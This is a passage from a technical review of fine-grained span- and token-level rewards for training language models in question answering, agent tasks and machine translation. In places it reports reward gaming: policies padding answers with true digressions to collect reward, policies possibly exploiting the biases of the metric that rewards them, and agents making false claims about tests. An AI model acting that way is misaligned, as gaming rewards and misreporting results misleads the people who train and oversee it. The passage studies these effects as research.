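Leaving out the irrelevance reward had the largest effect. Without it, a true digression earned the full +0.5, and the policy copied so much from the passages that its answers averaged 179 tokens, close to the limit of 200. For a question about the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, it generated an account of the accident and the salvage, followed by the total cost of the disaster, stated twice.

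Without the factual reward, each digression carried a penalty of 0.3 and the answers shrank to 78 tokens. The policy tended to reply directly without drawing on the passages, and its share of accurate sentences fell below the starting model's. For example, it gave about $2 billion as the cost of raising the *Costa Concordia*, but according to the passages, that sum also covered compensation for the victims, towing and scrapping.

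The completeness reward mattered less. Training without it produced short, accurate answers that left out useful background, though they still scored slightly higher on completeness than the starting model's answers.

The rewards also conflicted during training. In the first 250 steps, relevance rose quickly while completeness fell, and then both trends reversed. Accuracy improved throughout. Wu and colleagues compare relevance to precision and completeness to recall, which often conflict because including more information to avoid omissions tends to add irrelevant material.

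The experiments that removed a reward model show that the policy responds to each of the three rewards, but they can't show whether naming the error types helped, because removing a reward model also removes the locations of those errors. Testing that would require a comparison with a model trained on the same faulty sub-sentences and sentences, marked only as faulty. The comparison with ordinary RLHF doesn't isolate the effect of the types either, because it also changes where the rewards are placed and introduces the workers' corrections.

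Error types may still be useful here. Penalizing irrelevance shortens the answers and rewarding accuracy lengthens them, so a developer needs to be able to balance the two. A single "faulty" label would fix that balance in advance.

### Rewards for false spans in larger models

All of these results are from 2023 and come from models with fewer than a billion parameters. Later experiments have used models five to ten times as large, and language models rather than paid workers usually supply the labels. Most of these later experiments deal with false statements, which a language model can check against documents.

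Several newer methods reduce the incentive to pad an answer. Fine-Grained RLHF adds up the rewards of all the sentences, so every extra true sentence raises the total. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) instead adds the average factual reward per sentence to a reward for a correct final answer. Extra true sentences can still raise that average if the text contains a false one, but not once every sentence is true. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise defines accuracy as the share of an answer's claims that are true, and it separately rewards the share of relevant facts that the answer covers. These two measures correspond closely to the factual and completeness rewards in Fine-Grained RLHF.

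*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that a model could score very highly on accuracy and detail and still be useless. The irrelevance reward was meant to solve this problem.

*BALTO* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the best-documented test of training on marked false spans. In a pilot study, the model answered each financial question eight times, and for 95% of the questions at least one answer contained false or unsupported text. But such text made up only 2.8% of the tokens in an answer on average, so a single penalty for each faulty answer would fall mostly on correct text.

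The method uses a language model to extract the factual claims from an answer and check each one against the source documents. When a claim is false, the model marks the smallest part of the text that makes it false. For example, if only the percentage is wrong in the claim that revenue "declined by 11.4% in 2024", only "11.4%" receives a penalty.

The method then balances the penalties within each answer. Every false token gets an advantage of −1, where the advantage is the number by which the algorithm raises or lowers a token's probability. Every token in a supported claim gets

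$$\frac{N^-}{N^+}$$

where $N^-$ is the number of false tokens and $N^+$ the number of supported ones. With 4 false tokens and 80 supported ones, each supported token gets +0.05, and the positive and negative amounts cancel exactly. All other tokens get zero, and so does every token of an answer without errors. Adding true sentences spreads the same positive total over more tokens, so it doesn't bring the extra reward that it brings under Fine-Grained RLHF.

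Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open models from Alibaba with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, and tested each on three benchmarks that require answers to stick to given documents. Their method produced the most faithful answers in all six cases, scoring on average 3.1 points higher on faithfulness than the strongest other training method, and up to 6.7 points higher. A combined score for faithfulness and informativeness was also 2.7 points higher on average, so the models did not simply become more cautious. Some of the competing methods also rewarded individual tokens, so the gain can't come from token-level rewards alone, and the balancing probably contributed.

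Li and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, their updates are less noisy than those from a single reward whenever $4\,\mathbb{E}[(N^-)^2]$ is smaller than the number of tokens in the answer. If every answer contained exactly the average share of false tokens from their pilot study, this condition would hold for answers of up to about 325 tokens. The updates might still be less noisy for longer answers, but the proof doesn't cover them.

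Other results conflict on whether detailed factual rewards are worth the extra work. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B with a fine-grained reward was more stable and made the model more faithful than training with a binary reward, which gave 1 to an answer without factual errors and 0 to any other. Of the errors that remained, 55% were missing dates or time periods that the documents contained, so omissions had become a bigger problem than false statements.

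*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) favours a binary reward for the whole answer. When the researchers instead used VeriScore, which checks the claims in an answer one by one, they had to stop after 1,000 steps, half the usual number, because further training made the model worse at other tasks. The financial study measured faithfulness to documents, while this one also considered general usefulness. A detailed reward may well improve faithfulness but harm general usefulness if training continues too long.

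### Rewards for named errors in larger models

Fewer experiments on larger models reward several error types separately. In a small experiment similar to the removal of the irrelevance reward, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, for factual accuracy with and without a relevance term in the reward. Accuracy scores on biographies and general factual prompts differed by less than 0.02 between the two runs.

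In this case the relevance term was too small to matter. It contributed about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3, whereas Fine-Grained RLHF adds or subtracts 0.3 at every sub-sentence. The trained model's replies to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, were almost five times as long as the original model's. The runs also lasted only 400 steps, 11% of the training in the method they reproduced.

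Other work uses the error type to decide how to treat an error. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images. It weights each error by its severity, which can depend on the error's type, and combines the weighted errors into one score for the whole caption. *Features as Rewards* (2026) instead lets the policy respond to a false span by retracting the claim or correcting it, and uses a separate reward model for each response because the two have to be judged differently.

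The most detailed recent test of named error types used agents that carry out computer tasks by typing commands. In *MiRL*, Tian, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-4B, another open Alibaba model, on 2,017 such tasks. A larger model checked every step, marked the faulty ones and replaced them with corrections so that the agent could continue. Claude Opus 5 then sorted the 12,746 faulty steps into types. Eight types accounted for 52.1% of them, including "Makes false claims about tests" and "Fails to produce runnable commands". Most of the remaining errors were specific to a single task.

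Training starts just before a step at which the agent made one of these eight errors. To recreate that situation, Tian and colleagues reran the earlier commands in a fresh copy of the computer environment and kept the starting point only if every command gave exactly the same output as before. Of 640 starting points, 219 passed, from 189 different tasks. The agent then continues from there, and a judge model reads its next five steps together with the definition of the error. The reward is

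$$r = r_o \wedge r_e$$

where $r_o$ is 1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and $r_e$ is 1 if the agent avoided the named error. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", so the agent gets a reward of 1 only if both are 1. Fine-Grained RLHF adds its rewards, which allows accuracy to pay for irrelevance. Here, success on the task can't make up for the error.

Tian and colleagues tested the trained agent in situations it had not seen in training. The measured errors fell by an average of between 43% and 57%, according to two judge models. The agent also became better at whole tasks. It scored 51.8% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a set of 100 command-line tasks, while TMax-4B, which started from the same base model and trained in 14,600 environments, scored 47.4%. The new method needed only 35% as many practice runs as TMax-4B. On the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, the two scored about the same, at 21.3%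 and 20.6%. The lead on Terminal-Bench Lite may be slightly exaggerated, because Tian and colleagues also used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.

Tian and colleagues measured the two parts of their method separately. On Terminal-Bench Lite, starting the agent just before a known error contributed 7.9 points, and the reward for avoiding that error contributed 6.5. The second figure comes closer to measuring the value of naming the error, because the judge looks for one specific fault. But it also includes the benefit of having any judgment of the agent's next steps, and a judge that looked for every kind of mistake might have produced part of the same gain.

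The method also scored at least 4.2 points higher on Terminal-Bench Lite than a system in which a judge graded the agent's whole attempt against criteria written for each task. That system used the same number of tasks, but Tian and colleagues picked them at random rather than by the errors the tasks had provoked, so this gap again combines the effects of naming an error and knowing which tasks provoke it.

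## Translation: training on marked spans and severity grades

Machine translation has a large supply of error labels that were collected to rank systems, not to train them. Since 2021, professional translators have marked the errors of leading systems for the translation competition at WMT, an annual conference. In 2024, two groups of researchers used such labels to improve translation models. One group trained a model on the marked translations, and the other trained a model using rewards from an error detector trained on translators' marks. Both methods use the location and severity of each error but make almost no use of its type.

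### How translators mark errors

The labels follow Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors that each project adapts to its needs. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, drew up the version behind the WMT labels. A translator works through a document in segments of one or more sentences, highlights each error, and gives it a category and a severity. These are the main categories:

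| Category | Faults it covers |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mistranslation, omission, addition, untranslated text |
| Fluency | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, register, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Unsuitable or inconsistent terms |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for names, dates, times, currencies, addresses or telephone numbers |
| Non-translation | A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out separate errors |

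A major error may mislead the reader because it changes the meaning considerably or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but would not mislead anyone. Many versions of MQM add a critical grade, but Freitag and colleagues left it out because they expected the line between major and critical errors to be too subjective.

Each error then carries a penalty:

| Error | Penalty |
|---|---|
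| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |

A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged over the translators who marked it. Translators mark at most five errors per segment, so the worst possible score is 25. To set the penalty for major errors, Freitag and colleagues tried values from 1 to 10 and found that 5 gave stable rankings while still separating the competing systems. They gave minor punctuation errors a small penalty because these hardly affect the meaning and software can easily fix them. Leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning, so it gets the full penalty of 5. These values are meant for ranking systems, and training a model may require different ones.

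When a span of text has several errors, the translator marks only the most severe one, using the order of the categories to break ties. The workers who labelled QA-FEEDBACK used only the order of the categories to choose which error to mark.

Severity and error type are closely related in these labels. In translations from English to German, 24% of accuracy errors were major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. The published shares imply that about three quarters of all major errors were mistranslations. A model trained on severity grades therefore also learns something about error types, even without category labels.

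Translators often disagree about where errors are, how severe they are, and which category they belong to. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had ten professionals relabel part of WMT's English–German data and compared the new labels with the originals. About 50% of errors overlapped with an error in the other set. Only 24% overlapped and had the same severity, 24% overlapped and had the same category, and 10% matched on both. Severity matched on about 47% of the overlapping errors, less than the 56% expected by chance given that two thirds of the errors in each set were minor. The comparison is harsh because the two groups used different tools and the original group marked about seven times as many errors per segment. But when translators relabelled the same documents two months later, only 29% of their errors overlapped with their own earlier ones.

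Kocmi and colleagues proposed a simpler procedure, Error Span Annotation, that drops the error types. Annotators mark each error as minor or major and then score the whole segment from 0 to 100. A typical annotator needed 34 seconds per segment instead of 49. Both procedures ordered 94.9% of the pairs of systems the same way as the original WMT labels. *Contrastive ESA*, a 2026 version of the procedure that shows several translations at once, also uses spans, two severity levels and a score. Types are apparently not needed to rank systems, but Kocmi and colleagues accept that labels without them are less helpful for finding out what a system does wrong.

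### Lowering the probability of a marked span

Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, trained translation models directly on MQM labels. Their fine-tuning method, Training with Annotations, needs no reward model and does not require the model to generate new translations during training. The model learns from translations that other systems submitted to WMT, including the mistakes in them.

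Suppose the correct translation of a sentence is "Give me an example of a blessing in adversity", and a system wrote "Give me a story about a blessing in disguise". A translator has marked "a story about" and "disguise". Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to reproduce the whole sentence, errors included. Training with Annotations instead divides the sentence into three kinds of text:

- "Give me" comes before the first error and gets the ordinary fine-tuning loss, which makes it more probable.
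- "a story about" and "disguise" are errors and get a loss that makes them less probable.
- "a blessing in" is correct but comes after an error, so it gets no loss at all.

Zhang and colleagues leave out the correct text after an error because the trained model should no longer make that error, so learning to continue from it may be useless or even misleading.

The loss on an error is

$$-w \log(1 - p_{\text{span}}), \qquad p_{\text{span}} = \prod_{t \in \text{span}} p_t$$

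where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token $t$ after the text before it, and $w$ is the penalty from MQM. This is called an unlikelihood loss. It is zero when the model would never write the span and grows as the span becomes more probable.

If a major error consists of two tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the probability of the span is $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, and the loss is $-5 \log 0.8 = 1.12$. Penalizing each token separately would give $-5(\log 0.5 + \log 0.6) = 6.02$. This loss is larger because it approaches zero only when both tokens become improbable, whereas the span loss does so when either one does.

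This matters because an error often contains harmless tokens. If the model splits "disguise" into "dis" and "guise", the mistake lies in "dis", since "guise" is the sensible continuation after it. Suppose the model gives "dis" a probability of 0.2 and "guise" 0.99. Differentiating each loss, without the factor $w$, shows how hard it pushes down the model's raw score for each token.

| Token | Probability | Push from the span loss | Push from separate token losses |
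|---|---|---|---|
| "dis" | 0.20 | 0.198 | 0.20 |
| "guise" | 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.99 |

Separate token losses most strongly penalize the token that contributes least to the error. The span loss has almost no effect on "guise", and it needs no rule about which parts of a word or phrase are wrong.

The method uses the location of every error and its severity, through $w$, but hardly uses its type. Zhang and colleagues reduced the penalty for non-translations from 25 to 5, the same as for any other major error. The only remaining distinction between types is the lower penalty for minor punctuation errors. A mistranslated name and a serious grammatical error of the same length and probability get the same loss.

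### Results with the same labels used in different ways

Zhang and colleagues used a model with 602 million parameters, small even for 2024. They first trained one version to translate English to German and another to translate Chinese to English. They then fine-tuned each on about 30,000 translations submitted to WMT in 2020 and 2021, roughly ten for each source text. Between 11% and 14% of the tokens in an average translation were in a marked error.

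They compared their method with several others that used the same data. Plain fine-tuning ignored the labels. DPO used them only to decide which of two translations was better, by comparing total penalties. Filtered fine-tuning kept only the error-free submissions and the human reference translations. A sequence-level version of Training with Annotations applied the unlikelihood loss to a whole translation if it contained any error. They scored the results with two automatic metrics, MetricX-23 and COMET-20. MetricX-23 estimates the MQM penalty, so lower is better, while higher is better for COMET-20.

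| Training data and method | English–German MetricX | English–German COMET | Chinese–English MetricX | Chinese–English COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4.203 | 0.429 | 4.938 | 0.066 |
| **Submissions only** | | | | |
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.573 | 0.481 | 4.253 | 0.255 |
| DPO | 3.792 | 0.455 | 4.072 | 0.113 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.944 | 0.507 | 4.091 | 0.277 |
| **Submissions and references** | | | | |
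| Plain fine-tuning | 3.159 | 0.491 | 4.094 | 0.271 |
| DPO | 3.564 | 0.442 | 4.063 | 0.113 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 2.950 | 0.499 | 4.004 | 0.289 |
| Sequence-level version | 3.158 | 0.485 | 3.993 | 0.284 |
| Training with Annotations | 2.882 | 0.513 | 3.965 | 0.290 |

For English to German, Training with Annotations was significantly better than every alternative on both metrics. For Chinese to English, its lead was much smaller. With references included, it was statistically tied with the sequence-level version on both metrics, and on COMET it was also tied with filtered fine-tuning, which discards every faulty translation.

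In English-to-German translation, DPO did worse than plain fine-tuning, although it had more information. Zhang and colleagues tried seven ways of building the preference pairs for DPO, and this result came from the one that worked best when references were included. Pairing the human reference with the best submission gave a MetricX score of 6.259, much worse than no fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results of DPO and the sequence-level version to the credit assignment problem.

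However, the sequence-level version was probably a weak baseline. A translation in the training data has about 39 tokens. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.8, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.00017, so the unlikelihood loss, which works well on short spans, is practically zero and has almost no effect. A sequence-level penalty designed for long texts might have come closer to the result with marked spans.

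Both metrics are automatic, and MetricX-23 was trained on the same 2020 and 2021 MQM labels as the models. COMET-20, which was not trained on those labels, showed the same lead for Training with Annotations in English-to-German translation.

### What each part of the method contributed

Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of their method one at a time, using only the submissions.

| Training | English–German MetricX | Chinese–English MetricX |
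|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 3.573 | 4.253 |
| Leave out the marked errors | 3.488 | 4.120 |
| Also penalize the marked errors | 3.325 | 4.088 |
| Also leave out correct text after the first error | 2.944 | 4.091 |

The first and last additions need only the errors' locations. Together they account for about three quarters of the improvement over plain fine-tuning in English to German and about four fifths in Chinese to English. The penalty, the only part that uses severity, contributed the rest. These shares depend on the order in which the parts were added. The largest step, leaving out later text, helped only one of the two language pairs, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain why.

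The form of the penalty also mattered. Replacing the unlikelihood loss with one that minimizes the log-probability of the span worsened MetricX from 2.944 to 3.477 in English to German and from 4.091 to 4.730 in Chinese to English. That loss has no minimum, so it keeps rewarding the model for making an error less probable even once the model would never write it.

No run weighted all errors equally, so we can't tell whether severity grades improved the models or whether marking the error spans alone would have been enough.

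### When a model marks the errors

The method depends on existing labels, which describe other systems' mistakes. Professionals would have to label the trained model's own translations, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this instead. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro examples of how translators had marked other translations of the same source text, and asked it to mark their starting model's output. Professional translators then marked the same output.

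Gemini's marks reached a character-level F1 of 19.14 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of Gemini's marked characters that the translators had also marked, with recall, the share of the translators' marked characters that Gemini found. Precision was 14.34%, so about six in seven of the characters Gemini marked were outside any error the translators had found. Recall was 28.76%. Fine-tuning a model on MQM labels worked even less well.

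Zhang and colleagues take this as an argument against reinforcement learning with an automatic annotator. But an F1 score also falls when competent people disagree about where an error begins and ends, as translators often do. In an earlier paper, *The Devil is in the Errors* (2023), Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues prompted Google's PaLM-2 to name the span, severity and category of each error, a method they called AutoMQM. The larger version of the model found more than half of the words in major errors, but its spans averaged about five words, while the translators' averaged about two. A penalty based on the model's spans would apply to many of the words in errors, but also to several correct words beside them.

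### Token rewards from an error detector

In the second experiment, reported in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*, Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) trained translation models with PPO, using rewards from xCOMET, an automatic error detector. xCOMET's error marks are noisy, but it can produce an unlimited supply of them.

In *XCOMET*, Guerreiro, Rei and colleagues (2023) built the detector in two sizes, with 3.5 and 10.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about a million human scores for whole translations and 176,000 MQM examples, some with artificial errors. It scores the whole translation and tags each token as correct or as part of a minor, major or critical error. It doesn't tag the type of error, so a policy trained on its tags receives no error types.

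The smaller version, which Ramos and colleagues used, had an average F1 of about 27 out of 100 when it had a human reference to compare with the translation, and 24 without one. Guerreiro and colleagues measured this on different translations from those in the Gemini test, so the scores are not directly comparable. The detector was better at detecting that a translation contained an error. When the researchers altered correct Chinese–English translations, it flagged at least one error in 99.8% of those with a changed negation and about 97% of those with a changed number.

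In Ramos and colleagues' method, the policy translates a text, xCOMET tags the translation, and a table called a severity map turns each tag into a number. Each token then gets a reward, which is the same for all tokens in a word. In the comparison that best isolates reward density, the policy instead gets one reward for the whole translation, a weighted average of the same severity marks.

They tested three models: NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion parameters; Tower, a language model with 7 billion that Unbabel specialized for translation; and Gemma 2, a general model from Google with 9 billion. COMET-22, a later version of the COMET metric, gave these scores, where higher is better:

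| Model and test | Fine-tuning only | One reward per text | One reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLLB, English–German, WMT18 | 87.18 | 87.10 | 88.27 |
| NLLB, German–English, WMT18 | 87.22 | 87.21 | 87.91 |
| NLLB, English–French, IWSLT2017 | 86.01 | 86.08 | 87.17 |
| NLLB, French–English, IWSLT2017 | 88.22 | 88.31 | 88.46 |
| NLLB, English–German, WMT24 | 65.20 | 65.40 | 66.43 |
| Tower, English–German, WMT24 | 72.18 | 72.41 | 74.66 |
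| Gemma 2, English–German, WMT24 | 69.86 | 70.39 | 71.12 |

The single reward barely changed the scores in most tests, while token rewards raised all seven scores. Frequent rewards were not enough by themselves. When Ramos and colleagues based token rewards on BLEU, which counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference, the English–French score stayed at 86.00. Marks from the detector, xCOMET, were more useful but took about 0.08 seconds per token to compute, roughly 400 times as long as BLEU.

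Ramos and colleagues also tried contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a relative of DPO, on pairs that xCOMET had ranked. In most tests, its COMET-22 score was lower than that of ordinary fine-tuning. Preference pairs did poorly in both experiments. CPO may have done poorly here partly because it learns from a fixed set of translations, whereas PPO gets feedback on new ones as the policy changes.

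### Turning severity grades into rewards

A label such as "major" has no natural numerical value. Ramos and colleagues compared five severity maps in English–French training with NLLB.

| Map | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| Standard MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| Reversed MQM | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Custom | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
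| Reversed custom | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

Fine-tuning alone had scored 86.01, so four of the five maps brought no improvement. The standard MQM values, which work well for ranking systems, barely changed the model's score and did slightly worse than one reward per text, which scored 86.08. In this language pair, token rewards had an advantage only with the custom map.

Severity grades made little difference by themselves. The standard map distinguishes three grades of error and the binary map distinguishes none, but their scores differ by only 0.10. Switching from the standard map to the custom one, which has the same grades, raised the score by 1.20.

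Ramos and colleagues attribute the custom map's success to its gradual steps, since each value is half the one before and large jumps can make training unstable. But the reversed custom map has equally regular steps and brought no gain. The two maps also differ in sign, because the custom map gives +1 even to a word in a critical error. Positive values alone don't explain the result either, since the reversed MQM map has no negative values and did worst of all. Its jumps are much larger, with 25 for a correct word and 5 for a minor error. The custom map, which did best, is the only one with both small steps and positive rewards, and we can't tell from five runs on one language pair which property matters or whether the combination would work elsewhere.

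Positive rewards may favour longer translations, much as Fine-Grained RLHF favoured true digressions. The standard map gives a translation without errors 0 whatever its length, but the custom map gives 80 for ten correct one-token words and 88 for eleven. Ramos and colleagues expect PPO's limit on the size of each update to reduce this effect. A translation also has less room for padding than an answer to a question, because the source text determines what it should contain.

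### Human ratings and automatic scores

All the gains so far are on automatic metrics. Ramos and colleagues also asked two professional translators to rate 200 examples from the WMT18 English–German test on a scale from 0 to 100, without marking errors. The last column below shows the COMET-22 scores on the full test.

| NLLB training | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 59.5 | 53.2 | 87.02 |
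| Fine-tuning only | 64.5 | 54.2 | 87.18 |
| One reward per text | 66.8 | 57.6 | 87.18 |
| One reward per token | 66.9 | 56.1 | 88.27 |
| Human reference | 76.0 | 60.0 | |

In this table, the single reward is xCOMET's score for the whole translation. The translators rated the results of training with it about as highly as those with token rewards, and both above fine-tuning alone. On COMET-22, token rewards gained more than a point, while the single reward gained nothing. Someone relying on that automatic score alone would have concluded that only token rewards worked.

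A second human test did favour token rewards. On WMT24, translations by Tower averaged 82.6 with token rewards, 2.3 points more than with a single reward. Ramos and colleagues had sampled equal numbers of texts from several ranges of length, and the advantage was larger for longer texts, as the credit assignment argument predicts. But the two tests also used different models, so length may not be the only reason their results differed.

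One automatic score, chrF, fell sharply with token rewards, although BLEU rose in both directions. chrF compares short sequences of characters with a reference. It fell from 67.59 after fine-tuning to 60.07 in English to French, and from 67.69 to 61.17 in French to English. Ramos and colleagues suggest that training on tokens may have reduced character-level accuracy. chrF fell with all five severity maps, so the custom values did not cause the drop. Human raters saw only German translations, so it is unknown whether French readers would have noticed a difference.

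### Scoring a model with a relative of its reward

Metric scores may differ from translators' judgments because the metrics are related to the reward. xCOMET supplied the rewards and was also an evaluation metric. Its architecture follows that of CometKiwi, another of those metrics, and it builds on work by the group that made COMET-22. A policy trained to score well on xCOMET may therefore also score well on related metrics, whether or not its translations are better.

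Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, call this problem metric interference. In one test, they used a metric to choose the best of 20 Chinese translations of each English sentence. Choosing with COMET-22 raised the COMET-22 score from 87.22 to 88.38 but lowered BLEU from 44.46 to 40.21. The 1.16-point rise in COMET-22 is the same size as the gain from token rewards in English-to-French translation. Choosing with BLEURT, a different metric, also distorted the COMET-22 scores of individual translations, though less strongly. Using a second metric for evaluation is therefore a weak safeguard if the two metrics were trained on similar data.

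Pombal and colleagues also trained small models on data selected with different metrics. The model trained on data selected with xCOMET got the highest xCOMET scores, but the one trained on data selected with CometKiwi did better on COMET-22, BLEURT, BLEU and chrF. These distortions were weaker than those they found when using a metric to choose among finished translations. They did not test reinforcement learning, so the size of the effect on Ramos and colleagues' results is unknown.

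Interference can't explain everything in those results. BLEU, which is unrelated to xCOMET, was higher with token rewards than with fine-tuning alone in six of the seven tests. Both kinds of reward came from xCOMET, so both gave the policy the same opportunity to exploit xCOMET's biases, though token rewards may have made it better at doing so. That suspicion is reasonable for WMT18, where only the metrics showed an advantage for token rewards, but on WMT24 translators saw one too. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) later took more care to avoid interference by reserving one metric for choosing translations and evaluating them with several others and with human raters.

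### Token rewards in a larger system

The most prominent successor is TranslateGemma, a set of open translation models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The Google Translate Research Team trained them in two stages, first on human and Gemini translations, then with reinforcement learning on a mixture of rewards (*TranslateGemma Technical Report*, 2026). One reward comes from a 27-billion-parameter version of AutoMQM that the team fine-tuned on MQM labels from 2020 to 2023. Another marks spans that don't sound like a native speaker wrote them.

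The team combines a score for the whole translation, such as the one from MetricX, with credit from marked spans. Every token gets the same credit from the overall score, and the span credit is then added token by token. A good translation with one wrong word can thus receive positive credit on every token and a deduction at that word. The team uses the standard MQM penalties, which brought no gain when Ramos and colleagues used them alone. They may work better here because the overall score already rewards correct text, which the penalties leave at zero. The report does not include a run without the marked spans, so their contribution is unknown.

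MetricX scores improved in all 55 language pairs tested. Professional translators then marked errors in ten pairs, comparing the 27-billion-parameter model with the Gemma 3 model it started from. They found clear improvements in seven, including English to Marathi, where the average penalty fell from 4.7 to 3.1. English to German and Czech to German did not improve, and Japanese to English got worse, with the penalty rising from 11.6 to 13.4.

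For English to German, the MetricX score improved from 1.63 to 1.19, but the penalty assigned by human translators rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The two evaluations used different texts, but MetricX was also one of the training rewards, so metric interference probably explains part of the difference.

In Japanese-to-English translation, the model mistranslated more names of people, places and organizations but made fewer errors of other kinds. The error types made this visible, whereas a total penalty would have shown only that the translations were worse. Training made no comparable use of the types, and penalized a mistranslated name the same as any other error of equal severity.

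Other recent work uses error types to train models that judge translations. In *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026), such a model earns part of its reward for naming the right types of error, with partial credit when its list overlaps with the correct one. *Unlocking Fine-Grained Translation Quality Estimation in LRMs* (2026) reports that training a reasoning model to find errors improved its detection of most MQM types in English–German translations. Better detectors could make token rewards more accurate, but neither experiment uses error types to train a translation model.

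Dense rewards can also work without error labels. *PAMT* (2026) trains a model that reasons in steps before it translates, and rewards each step by how much more predictable it makes a reference translation. It divides that reward equally among the step's tokens. The method requires a reference translation for every source text, but nobody has to mark errors, grade them or name their types.

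## Expert labels for five types of error in explanatory answers

The translation experiments trained models on the location and severity of errors, without explanations of what was wrong. In *Localizing and Mitigating Errors in Long-form Question Answering*, Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) asked experts to write a reason for every span they marked. Their dataset, HaluQuestQA, which they revised in 2025, has 698 questions, two answers to each and about 1,800 marked spans. They then trained one model to write similar comments about missing information, and had a second model use those comments to rewrite answers.

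### Five types, each with a written reason

The questions come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for plain explanations of complicated things. Each question has two answers, the forum's highest-voted reply and one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Three experts in each of seven subjects marked the errors in both answers and then chose the better one. All had university training in their field, and they needed 15 to 20 minutes per question. The labels and preferences together cost £3,000, or about £2.15 per answer.

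The workers who labelled QA-FEEDBACK checked answers against supplied passages. These experts relied on their own knowledge and on sources they looked up.

| Error type | What the expert marks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question misconception | A false assumption in the question | Prison food has no nutritional value |
| Factuality | A false statement | Uranium is a fairly rare element |
| Relevance | Text that doesn't help to answer the question | The writer's wife gets migraines too |
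| Completeness | A span with too little detail, or a whole answer that leaves something out | See below |
| References | An example, analogy or link, with a note on whether it helps | Extra internet data is like the weight of an envelope |

A misconception is an error in the question, so the expert notes whether the answer corrects it. Experts can use a reference label for praise or criticism. The scheme has no severity grades.

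One question is how copyright differs from trademark. The Reddit answer, which uses the rock band AC/DC as its example, is that a trademark protects a logo and a copyright protects content. An expert marked the sentence about copyright as incomplete because the answer "fails to mention the broader scope of copyright protection" beyond music and lyrics. A writer can see from this reason what to add, which the label "incomplete" alone would not show. But the criticism is only partly fair, because the answer later mentions that copyright covers images such as album covers.

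The types can also overlap in practice. GPT-4 wrote that the artificial ingredients in diet sodas can contribute to poor health. An expert labelled the sentence incomplete, but explained that such ingredients don't necessarily harm health, which is an objection to its accuracy.

### What the overall preference hides

On average across the subjects, experts preferred GPT-4's answer for 80.7% of questions. Sachdeva and colleagues measured agreement between different experts' preferences on about 15% of the questions, using Krippendorff's alpha. The last column below converts alpha into an approximate rate of raw agreement, assuming these questions had the same split of preferences as the rest.

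| Subject | Preferred GPT-4 | Alpha | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 67% | 0.01 | 56% |
| Chemistry | 78% | 0.20 | 73% |
| Biology | 75% | 0.36 | 76% |
| Technology | 84% | 0.53 | 87% |
| Economics | 86% | 0.31 | 83% |
| History | 91% | 0.52 | 92% |
| Law | 84% | 0.59 | 89% |

The average alpha is 0.36, and in physics the experts agreed no more often than expected by chance. But each subject had only about 13 to 17 shared questions, so the differences between subjects are uncertain.

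Experts may disagree about which answer is better because they care about different things. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026), five experts ranked long reports written by AI research tools. Two experts gave the same verdict on only 55% of pairs of reports. Agreement rose to 82.9% when cases where only one of them declared a tie received half credit. The experts also rated separate qualities of some reports. One expert's preferences most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended heavily on whether the citations supported the claims.

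HaluQuestQA's error labels show weaknesses that the 80.7% figure does not. Human and GPT-4 answers both scored well on factuality and relevance but poorly on completeness and references. GPT-4 sometimes invented web links, and human writers sometimes went off topic. About 40% of the questions in technology and economics contained a misconception.

GPT-4's answers were probably incomplete partly because Sachdeva and colleagues told it to match the length of the human answer, and the answers averaged about 100 words. The five error types also don't cover some of what the experts valued. When explaining their preferences, the experts often mentioned clarity, conciseness and ease of understanding.

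### A feedback model for missing information

Sachdeva and colleagues trained their feedback model only on completeness errors, which they considered the most serious problem in the answers. They split 509 answers into sentences and labelled each sentence complete or incomplete, attaching the expert's reason to the incomplete ones. They labelled a whole sentence incomplete even if the expert had marked only a phrase in it.

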